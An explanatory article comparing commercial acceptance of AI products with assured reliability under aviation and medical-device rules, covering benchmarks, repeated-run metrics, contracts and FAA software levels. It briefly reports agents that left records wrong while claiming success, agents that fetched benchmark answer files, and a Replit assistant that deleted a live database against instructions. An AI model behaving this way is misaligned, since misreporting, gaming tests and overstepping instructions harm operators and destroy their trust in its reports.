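# Commercial acceptance and assured reliability of AI in safety-critical use

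## How does accepting an AI product differ from assuring its reliability?

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as sorting photographs, reading medical scans and guiding aircraft. For most tasks, a product succeeds commercially if customers find it useful often enough to justify its price. When a wrong output can injure or kill someone, an examiner other than the seller usually also wants evidence that dangerous failures are rare or contained, and wants to know the conditions under which that evidence holds. Engineers drew this distinction long before machine learning, and most of the vocabulary comes from work on spacecraft, aircraft and ordinary software.

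### Who decides, and who bears the loss

A use is safety-critical if poor performance could cause severe injury or major damage. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* also counts mission failure as a harm, and under it software can qualify even if it only detects a hazard or limits the damage from one. Whether a program is safety-critical depends on how it is used, since much the same code may sort photos on a phone and flag tumours in a clinic.

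Acceptance is a customer's decision to take a product, or a vendor's decision to release it. The ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017) vocabulary of systems and software engineering defines acceptance criteria as those a system must satisfy for a user, customer or "other authorized entity" to accept it. The purchaser usually runs the acceptance test on its own premises, with the vendor taking part, to check that the product meets the contract. The parties largely decide what the criteria are. NASA's guidance for its own software projects, for example, includes a clear understanding of what the customer wants the product to do as one criterion. A benchmark score, a price or a satisfaction rate can also be an acceptance criterion, even if it has nothing to do with safety.

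Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. The conditions are easy to overlook. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would call the brakes unreliable, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. Leveson adds that without a stated or assumed requirement there can be no failure, since any behaviour is acceptable.

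Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets its requirements, based on evidence others can examine. A system can be highly reliable and still have no assurance if nobody has gathered the evidence or nobody outside the company may see it. This evidence is usually presented in an assurance case, which ISO/IEC/IEEE describe as a reasoned and auditable document that connects a claim to its arguments, evidence and explicit assumptions. Who does the checking also matters. NASA reserves the phrase "independent verification and validation" for work by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer.

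Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an accredited body, that a product meets the applicable rules. "Approval" is a looser term that also covers the authorisation of medical products. The maker must prove that the product complies. Under the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, part of the US aviation rules, an applicant for a type certificate (the approval of an aircraft design) must show that the design meets the requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also required that an aircraft have no feature or characteristic that makes it unsafe for its category. An ordinary sale has no such condition, so a product can pass every test in the contract and still be dangerous in a way the contract doesn't cover.

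The decision is taken away from buyer and seller because other people stand to lose. When a commercial AI product goes wrong, the customer often bears the loss and can often recover some of it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the Australian government, which contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently produced by AI. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. A passenger or a patient has written no acceptance criteria and has no practical way to inspect the product, and a refund does not undo an injury. The maker and the operator may also lose money and reputation, but the physical loss falls on people who took no part in the decision. Leveson observes that people who can no longer control the risks around them demand that government do it for them. The alternative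 is to go to court afterwards, which in Leveson's view can stifle innovation and raise costs.

### Reliable systems that are unsafe, and the reverse

A system can be very reliable and still unsafe. Leveson's book begins its criticism of traditional safety engineering with the assumption that safety and reliability are the same, and its best counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's landing legs deployed during descent, they produced spurious signals, which engineers knew to expect. The onboard software treated the signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still above the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact, so making either one more reliable would not have saved the mission.

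NASA's standard distinguishes verification, which confirms that a product reflects its specified requirements ("you built it right"), from validation, which confirms that it fulfils its intended use ("you built the right thing"). The lander's software could have passed any amount of verification against its own specification.

Fail-safe design aims for the opposite combination, a system that can fail often without harming anyone. If every failure leaves the system in a state where the hazard cannot act, frequent failures are inconvenient and expensive but not dangerous. An AI scan reader that gives no result on one scan in five, and passes those scans to a radiologist, is unreliable as a labour-saving device but may still be safe. Making a system safer can also make it less reliable, since a system that enters its safe state when uncertainty is even slight will complete its task less often.

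Leveson concludes from such cases that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It seems beyond dispute that reliability is not sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on whether the system has a safe state to retreat to. A photo sorter can stop at any moment, but an aircraft a few metres above the runway has far fewer safe options, so the loss of a function may itself be the hazard. AI auditors have begun to make the same distinction between reliability and safety. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) treats "performs correctly" and "fails safely" as separate audits with separate methods, though it still lists the assessment of recovery and graceful degradation as an emerging area.

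### What a trained model is, and what a test score measures

In conventional software, an engineer writes the rules, and a reviewer can trace each rule back to a requirement. A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To build an image classifier, developers collect correctly labelled pictures. A training program runs each picture through the function, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the function labels most pictures correctly. Nobody has written a rule for what a tumour or a runway looks like, so there is no rule to review. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency told a conference of aviation directors in September 2026 that the behaviour of such a model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it" (EASA, 2026).

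A model with enough parameters can memorise the labels of its training pictures without learning anything that applies to other pictures. Developers therefore keep some labelled pictures out of training as a test set, and measure accuracy on those to estimate generalisation, which is how well the model performs on inputs it was not trained on. They can easily spoil this estimate by putting scans of the same patient in both the training and test sets, or by repeatedly adjusting the model until its test score improves. In either case, the test pictures are no longer really new to the model.

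Even a clean held-out score measures performance only on images like the held-out ones. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs in actual use differ from those in training and testing, such as when a hospital buys a different scanner or an aircraft arrives at an airport with faded runway markings. Accuracy may then drop sharply even though no component has broken, and the outputs can look the same as before.

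The engineering response is to specify in advance a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work and for which its evidence holds. For a landing aid, these might include runway types, visibility, camera position and the angle of the sun. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) places the domain at the centre of EASA's learning assurance, the planned actions that show developers found and corrected errors in the learning process. A good definition is hard to write because a condition such as "daylight" leaves open whether anyone tested a low sun reflected off a wet runway. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposed a method for defining these domains because developers had no further guidance.

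### The three parts of a reliability claim

Pan and colleagues, who come from reliability engineering, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it includes a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. They say a benchmark average measures capability, or what a system can do, but not how dependably the system will do it in service.

The definition of failure has to cover more than wrong answers. An AI system that reaches the right result through an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy has also failed. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the case to a person. So two companies with the same product could honestly report quite different failure rates if only one of them counts referrals as failures.

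The envelope is similar to the operational design domain but somewhat wider. It includes the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system depends on, the changes its makers expect over time and any hostile conditions. It should cover the whole working arrangement. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong even though no single component appears to have failed.

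Evidence of reliability comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It remains valid only while conditions stay materially the same. If the developer changes the model, its instructions or one of its tools, the affected parts need testing again.

Pan and colleagues use public records to make one such claim about self-driving cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They define failure as a disengagement, or exit from autonomous mode, and their evidence is 479 disengagements from mandatory reports by four companies. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles, while Zoox had 58 and the highest rate, 0.593 per thousand miles. A reader who saw only the counts would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The claim covers only disengagements, which are not the same as crashes, and it leaves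 out cases where a car behaves dangerously and nobody takes over.

### One classifier, three uses

Suppose a company offers an image classifier for three jobs. It retrains the classifier for each job, and each version is right 99% of the time on held-out pictures.

| Use | Who decides | Who bears a wrong output | What the decision-maker has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting holiday photos | The buyer | The buyer | Is it useful enough for the price? |
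| Second reader of medical scans | A medical-device authority or accredited body, then the hospital | The patient | Does it find disease the first reader misses, in patients like these, without too many false alarms? |
| Only guidance for a landing | An aviation authority | Passengers, crew and people on the ground | How often, and in what conditions, will it lead to an unsafe landing, and what happens then? |

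For the photo sorter, the test score is almost enough to decide whether to buy it. If the buyer's holiday pictures resemble the test pictures, the buyer can expect about 50 in a collection of 5,000 to end up in the wrong album. These mistakes are visible, about equally serious, and take seconds to fix, so the buyer only needs to weigh the inconvenience against the price.

Errors in reading scans are not interchangeable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a tumour. A program that labels every scan healthy is right 99% of the time but finds no tumours. A program that finds 90 of the 100 tumours and raises 90 false alarms also makes 100 errors, so it has the same 99% accuracy. The authority and the hospital would therefore need separate figures for missed tumours and false alarms. Even then, they would not know the program's value as a second reader, which depends on whether it finds tumours that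 the radiologist missed. If both miss the faint ones, the second reading adds little. EASA also warns that people may trust an AI system's outputs too much or too little. A radiologist who reads less carefully because the software will check could leave patients worse off than before.

The classifier's 99% score measures its accuracy per picture, but the authority needs to know how reliable the guidance is per landing. Suppose the classifier judges from a camera whether the aircraft is in line with the runway, ten times a second for the last minute of the approach. Of those 600 pictures, it will misjudge six on average. If the errors are scattered, a rule that follows the majority of recent pictures can discard them, and the guidance may be much better than 99% reliable. But if the errors all come from low sun on a wet runway, and one approach in a hundred takes place in those conditions,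 the guidance will be wrong throughout that approach and correct on the other 99. Both cases would score 99%. At an airport with 300 landings a day, the second case would mean wrong guidance on three landings daily, whereas the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

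The pilots could abandon the approach and climb away if they knew something was wrong, but the classifier is their only guidance, so they have nothing to compare it with. EASA's suggested questions for regulators address these gaps: what the boundaries of the intended domain are, what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment of the operation. An applicant whose only evidence is the 99% figure could not answer any of them.

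## How do companies decide that an AI product is good enough to sell?

A company that sells an ordinary AI product chooses what evidence to gather, without having to answer questions like EASA's, and customers decide whether the evidence and the price persuade them. The company usually starts with standard tests, compares the product with its rivals, tries it with some real users and then releases it more widely. It may also promise business customers that the service will stay available, and larger customers often run their own tests. Most of this evidence consists of averages, which are useful to a buyer who cares about the total benefit over thousands of uses but show little about how the product fails.

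### Benchmarks and rival products

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the results. The headline score is normally the share of tasks the product gets right. Many AI products are now agents, which are models that operate other software to carry out tasks, so their benchmarks have to check what they did as well as what they wrote. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 507 customer-service and office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. A simulated user talks to the agent, and a program then inspects the business's records. The agent passes only if it has made every required change and no others.

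Scores differed widely between lines of business, which the overall figures don't show. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32% of the tasks overall, but 69% in retail and only 8% in car insurance. An insurer that relied on the overall figure would have expected almost four times as many successes as it got. Scores for the best model in the study, Claude Opus 5, ranged from 81% in retail to 50% in travel bookings.

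The average also counts every failure equally. In most failed runs, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. In about a tenth of failed runs, averaged across the models, it changed the records but left them wrong, and sometimes reported success.

The tests themselves can be faulty, including two of the best-known agent benchmarks. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Wrong answer keys make a product look worse than it is. GAIA sets research questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. The same team found that agents could sometimes reach the answers, which makes a product look better than it is. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, describes agents that went straight to websites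 hosting the answer file.

Comparing a model with its rivals is also difficult, because its score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives it tasks and tools. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compared published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led Anthropic's Claude models, but its lead shrank or reversed when all the models used the same harness. Anthropic reported a score of 84.3 for Claude Fable 5, which refused 20.9% of the trials on safety grounds. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over those trials, so the score reflects the work of both models.

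A small lead on a benchmark may not show that one model is better than another. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tested agents on programming tasks in a game engine, the order of the top five models changed when the researchers treated timed-out runs differently. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long chains of requests to simulated business software. GPT-5.5 came first on the longest chains with 72.7%, while the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 69.1%. The difference was well within the margin of error, yet GPT-5.5 cost about 22 times as much per attempt. A buyer for whom failures do little harm has good reason to choose the cheaper model.

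### Live users, staged release and uptime

Benchmarks don't measure whether people will want a product, so a company can test this by giving the new version to a random group of users and comparing how often they and the remaining users finish their tasks, complain or come back. This is good evidence of usefulness because the users and their requests are real, but it is poor evidence about rare harm. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it. Satisfaction ratings also reflect only the errors that users notice.

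Staged release limits the number of people a fault can reach. A company might offer the new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, while keeping the old version ready. This works when faults show up quickly and switching back undoes most of the damage, as with a photo sorter. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, the error may be discovered only months later, when every hospital already has the new version, and restoring the old one will not help the patient. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could also require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated pilot into normal use.

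Business customers may also receive a service-level promise, which usually covers availability, the share of time the service responds. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The promise normally doesn't cover whether the responses are correct, so a service could keep it while giving wrong answers all month. Vendors have a practical reason to leave out accuracy, since both sides can measure downtime automatically but could disagree about whether a legal summary was accurate.

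### The customer's own test

A customer can avoid some of these problems by testing products on its own kind of work. Ruby on Rails (2026), which maintains a widely used toolkit for building websites, compared 17 models on score, cost and speed. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 92%, but Fable 5.1 cost about 40% less and was among the fastest of the leading models. A comparison like this may be enough for a team choosing a coding assistant.

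The older Claude Fable 5 scored 90% in the same comparison, but it failed all three attempts at a task written like a security test report. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report. A team that mostly handled such reports could have bought Fable 5 because of its 90% score and found it useless for that work. Rails also warns that its results come from only three runs per task.

Customers with more to lose can set a stricter test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeating runs, varying the inputs, and recording how often the agent attempts prohibited actions and how often other controls block them. The tester sets minimum results before the runs begin, to avoid choosing a pass mark that the product has already reached. The tester also judges each measure separately, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another.

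Repeating the runs matters because agents often give different results on the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 87 tasks five times each with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Nearly a quarter of the variation in its recorded scores was due to which run the benchmark happened to record.

### Succeeding every time

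The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k runs of the same task. A more forgiving measure, pass@k, is the probability that it succeeds at least once. If every run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, then:

pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9^8), although it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts. The same multiplication applies to a long task in which every step has to go right. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37%.

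Testers do not know p, so they run a task n times, count the successes c, and estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *AgentWorld* (2026), which takes the measure from τ-bench, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. That estimate is very rough. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, the true pass^8 would be 17%, and one more success in the trials would have raised the estimate to 20%.

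Runs are rarely independent in the way the simple formula assumes. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of completing every task, while agent B always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both succeed on 90% of runs, but pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight runs, averages 43% for A and 90% for B. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task, and their results show how much real models differ in this kind of consistency.

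| Model | Success on a single run | Tasks completed on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had the same independent 66.5% chance of success on every run, that figure would be about 0.03%, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost equal success rates on a single run, but a task that succeeded in a customer's trial is much more likely to fail later with Kimi-K3. A customer testing GPT-6 Astra would soon find most of the tasks it cannot do and could give those to staff.

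Concentrated failures are easier to manage only if someone finds them. A scan reader that misses the same kind of tumour every time will have an excellent pass^k on all the other scans, and running it again will not find the tumours it missed.

Steps within a task are not independent either. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of individual subtasks. If the errors were independent, it would complete 35% of chains of 20 subtasks, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference arises because the grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that does well in the early parts of a simulated business tends to do well in the later ones. The 37% figure for 100 steps therefore shows how errors can build up, but it is a poor forecast of how any particular agent will perform.

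The size of the drop when a tester requires success on every run also depends on the model and the tasks. In the same study, the leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower when they had to succeed on all five runs than on an average run, whereas the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 26.3 points lower. *OpenGameEval* found a drop of about 31 points, but it measured from the share of tasks completed at least once in five attempts, which is a more generous baseline.

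METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, relates success to task length in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. In February 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the tasks by a factor of almost 14, and a model still fails one time in five at its 80% horizon.

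The method becomes less reliable as models get stronger. METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* describes the task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already complete most of the tasks.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University released a broader set of twelve metrics covering four dimensions of reliability. They published the final version at a machine-learning conference later that year. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA's 165 validation tasks and the 26 valid tasks from τ-bench.

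| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, choice of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Technical faults, changes in the environment, wording of the instruction | Made tools fail at random, changed data formats and reworded each task five ways |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 |
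| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | Had another AI model look for broken rules and grade the errors |

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The February version mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the team corrected this after four readers pointed it out.

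Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The researchers sort the tasks into groups by confidence and calculate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. If an agent's stated confidence is 90% on every task and it completes 60% of them, the gap is 0.3 and its calibration is 0.7. An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still give no warning of its mistakes, for instance if its stated confidence is always 70% and it is right 70% of the time. Discrimination addresses this weakness by measuring how often, across all pairs of one success and one failure, the agent was more confident about the success. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome.

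The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and it varies much less across agents than accuracy. On the Princeton dashboard, which combines the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability. For GAIA alone, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists one agent with 25.7% accuracy and another with 76.2%, both with a reliability of 0.82.

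Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The team found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 rates its reliability at 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench, so a model's score on one kind of work may not hold for another.

This flatness is partly due to how the score works, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on GAIA, at 12.9%, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, and none of the other 14 scores higher. Most agents also score close to the maximum for coping with technical faults, so they have little room to improve. A rise from 0.69 to 0.87 closes more than half of the gap to a perfect score, which makes it more significant than it looks next to the accuracy figures.

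The separate metrics are more informative. Agents usually handled tool failures, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, and one kept only 66% of its accuracy on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Newer models are better calibrated, but on GAIA they are not noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

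Agents' confidence in their own answers can also be too high or too low. On τ-bench, agents were severely overconfident. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found agents underconfident on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published scientific results. Their average pass rate was 93%, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%. A company that sent every low-confidence answer to a person would have paid staff to check mostly correct work.

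Rabanser and colleagues also calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. They leave it out of the overall average because the worst harm comes from rare events, which barely change an average, and they treat any decline in safety as a separate barrier to use. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits the most serious kind of violation on 1% of tasks would still score 0.99. A buyer would have to read the individual violations to know what went wrong. On τ-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

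The study used only one harness per benchmark. It also switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where possible, so it may overstate how consistent they are in ordinary use. The dashboard still covers the same 15 agents. For newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the closest thing to an update is the set of 20-run tests by Li and colleagues, though these measure only whether the outcome is the same each time.

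### What the contract leaves with the customer

Even after this testing, a vendor may promise very little about how its product will perform. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its models, the customer must judge whether the outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them, and must tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Anthropic supplies the service and its outputs "as is" and "as available", with no warranty that they are accurate, error-free or fit for a particular purpose, or that the service will run without interruption.

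Anthropic's terms limit what either side can recover to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and the limit applies even to negligence, as far as the law allows. A clinic that had paid $20,000 in a year and lost $2 million because of a wrong output could recover no more than $20,000 under the contract. Anthropic agrees to defend customers against claims that its service or outputs infringe intellectual property, but not against claims for injury. A patient has not signed the contract, so the limit does not by itself decide what the patient could claim in court.

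A company that offers an AI product to the public can also be held responsible for what the product tells people. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

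Some software contracts forbid uses in which a failure could kill someone. The use restrictions in Anthropic's commercial terms cover competing products, resale and reverse engineering, but do not mention danger to life. Any conditions on dangerous uses would have to come from the law, or from the separate usage policy and service-specific terms that customers must also follow. A contractual ban mainly protects the supplier, and a customer's staff may ignore it. The absence of a ban is not evidence that the product is safe for such uses.

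### When these criteria make sense

For many products, demanding higher reliability would be wasteful. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to write a reply to a customer and one minute to check a reply drafted by AI. If 90 drafts in 100 are usable, the clerk spends 100 minutes checking and another 100 rewriting the bad ones, instead of 1,000 minutes writing every reply. A perfect product would save only 100 minutes more. A vendor that spent a year proving its drafts were 99.99% reliable would probably have to charge more than the improvement was worth, and customers would go without a useful tool that year. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect.

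The calculation works because errors in the drafts are cheap, easy to see and easy to undo. If the clerk misses one bad reply in every 1,000 sent, and it costs the firm $10,000, the average loss is $10 per reply. The eight minutes saved on each reply are worth only $4 at a wage of $30 an hour, so the firm loses money even though the product is as accurate as before. Errors are harder to see when an agent changes the wrong record and reports success, as some did in tests by Li and colleagues. Some actions are also hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

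In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. A firm can turn the assistant into an autonomous system without changing the software if it stops having a clerk check the agent's drafts.

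## What do aviation and medical-device rules demand?

A firm can stop checking its agent's drafts without anyone's permission, but an aircraft maker that wants to rely on a computer this way must first show a regulator what would happen if the computer went wrong and how likely that is. A medical-device maker must show something similar, but has no table of permitted probabilities. In both industries, the more severe the possible harm, the more strictly the maker must develop the software, but the rules don't set a permitted failure rate for the software itself.

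### Severity and probability in aviation

The main US rule on system safety in large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. Under this rule, the more harm a failure condition could do, the less likely it has to be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes an advisory circular that describes one of the acceptable ways to comply. The current version, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), divides failure conditions into five classes.

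| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
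| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

The figures are approximate, so a calculated result up to three times the hazardous or catastrophic figure may still pass. The FAA does not ask applicants to calculate a probability for minor failure conditions. Whatever the calculated probability, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, unless the failure is so implausible that the FAA agrees to disregard it. Even a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure condition can happen.

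Designers reach such small probabilities by combining parts. If a catastrophe requires two independent failures, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance during a one-hour flight, the chance of both is 1 in 10 billion. This works only if nothing can cause both failures at once, so the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent.

A backup that has failed unnoticed also gives no protection. Since September 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) has required applicants to limit the likelihood of catastrophes that take only two failures, if either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight. For example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed, the other part may fail no more than about once in a million hours.

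Engineers assign the classes through a functional hazard assessment. They list each system's functions, then work out what would happen if each one stopped or worked wrongly. If a camera-based classifier that guides a landing shuts down with a clear warning while the aircraft is still high, the pilots can climb away, and the failure condition might be only major. If it shows the wrong position just above the ground, the result could be catastrophic. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) notes that a function that works wrongly is often more dangerous than one that stops.

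The maker of this classifier would have few ways to make its errors look rarer. It could count on the pilots to respond if they would recognise the problem and have time to act. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so the maker could not claim that pilots catch 99 wrong indications in 100. It also could not average the risk of a landing over a ten-hour flight, because a failure condition that arises only in one phase of flight has to meet the target for each flight. Applicants should usually assume that an aircraft will encounter the conditions it is designed for, so the maker would struggle to discount errors that occur only in low sun on a wet runway.

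A mistake in the severity class affects every later step. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on its 737 MAX, as major in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. In 2018 and 2019, two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after MCAS acted on data from a single faulty sensor on each and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them, and the 2024 circular does so.

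### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, during the design and certification of Concorde. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours, and estimated that system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents. To avoid having to add up the probability of every hazard, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

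(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Rushby derives the limit another way, from the idea that a catastrophic failure condition should not occur in the entire life of an aircraft type. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If there are ten systems with ten such failure conditions each, the limit for each condition is again about one in a billion per hour.

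Fleets are now much larger. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 450 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour would then have about a 36% chance of happening at least once, and a hundred such conditions would produce about 45 catastrophes. The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion limit because aircraft designed with it, along with the other safety rules, have had an acceptable record in service. Most failure conditions are presumably well below the limit.

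The FAA adds that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, and an error is not the same as a failure condition. Rabanser and colleagues' description of the target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours is therefore too simple.

### Why software has a level instead of a failure rate

The FAA intends these probability targets only for causes of failure that engineers can control statistically. The most common misunderstanding is that they also tell programmers how often their software may fail. A hydraulic pump wears out, and its maker can estimate how often from the records of similar pumps. A design error in software, by contrast, is present in every copy from the first day and has no effect until the software receives the inputs that trigger it. Every copy that receives those inputs fails in the same way, so a second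 computer running the same program offers no protection. According to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software guidelines, developing software to a given level does not establish its failure rate. A table published by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, lists a failure rate of one in a billion beside the strictest level. A reader could easily but mistakenly conclude that software developed to that level fails less than once in a billion hours.

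The severity of a failure's effects determines the software's development assurance level (DAL). Software is Level A if its failure could lead to a catastrophic failure condition, Level B for a hazardous one, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. The level determines how much work the developers must do to find and correct their mistakes.

Two sets of guidelines from SAE International, an engineering standards body, explain how to assign a level based on a hazard. ARP4761A covers safety assessment methods, and ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems. After the functional hazard assessment, engineers examine the proposed design to see which parts could contribute to each failure condition. They might draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They then use ARP4754B to assign the levels,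 which can sometimes be lower if several independent functions would all have to go wrong to cause the failure condition. Once a level is chosen, DO-178C sets its objectives, according to Ansys, an engineering software company.

The software team must also tell the safety engineers about any requirement it adds that doesn't come from the system's requirements, such as a limit on how long to wait for a sensor. The safety engineers must check that the addition creates no new hazard, and they assess the whole system again once its design is complete. Companies are still working out how to apply the latest guidelines. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) explains them further but adds no legal requirements.

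### What DO-178C asks at each level

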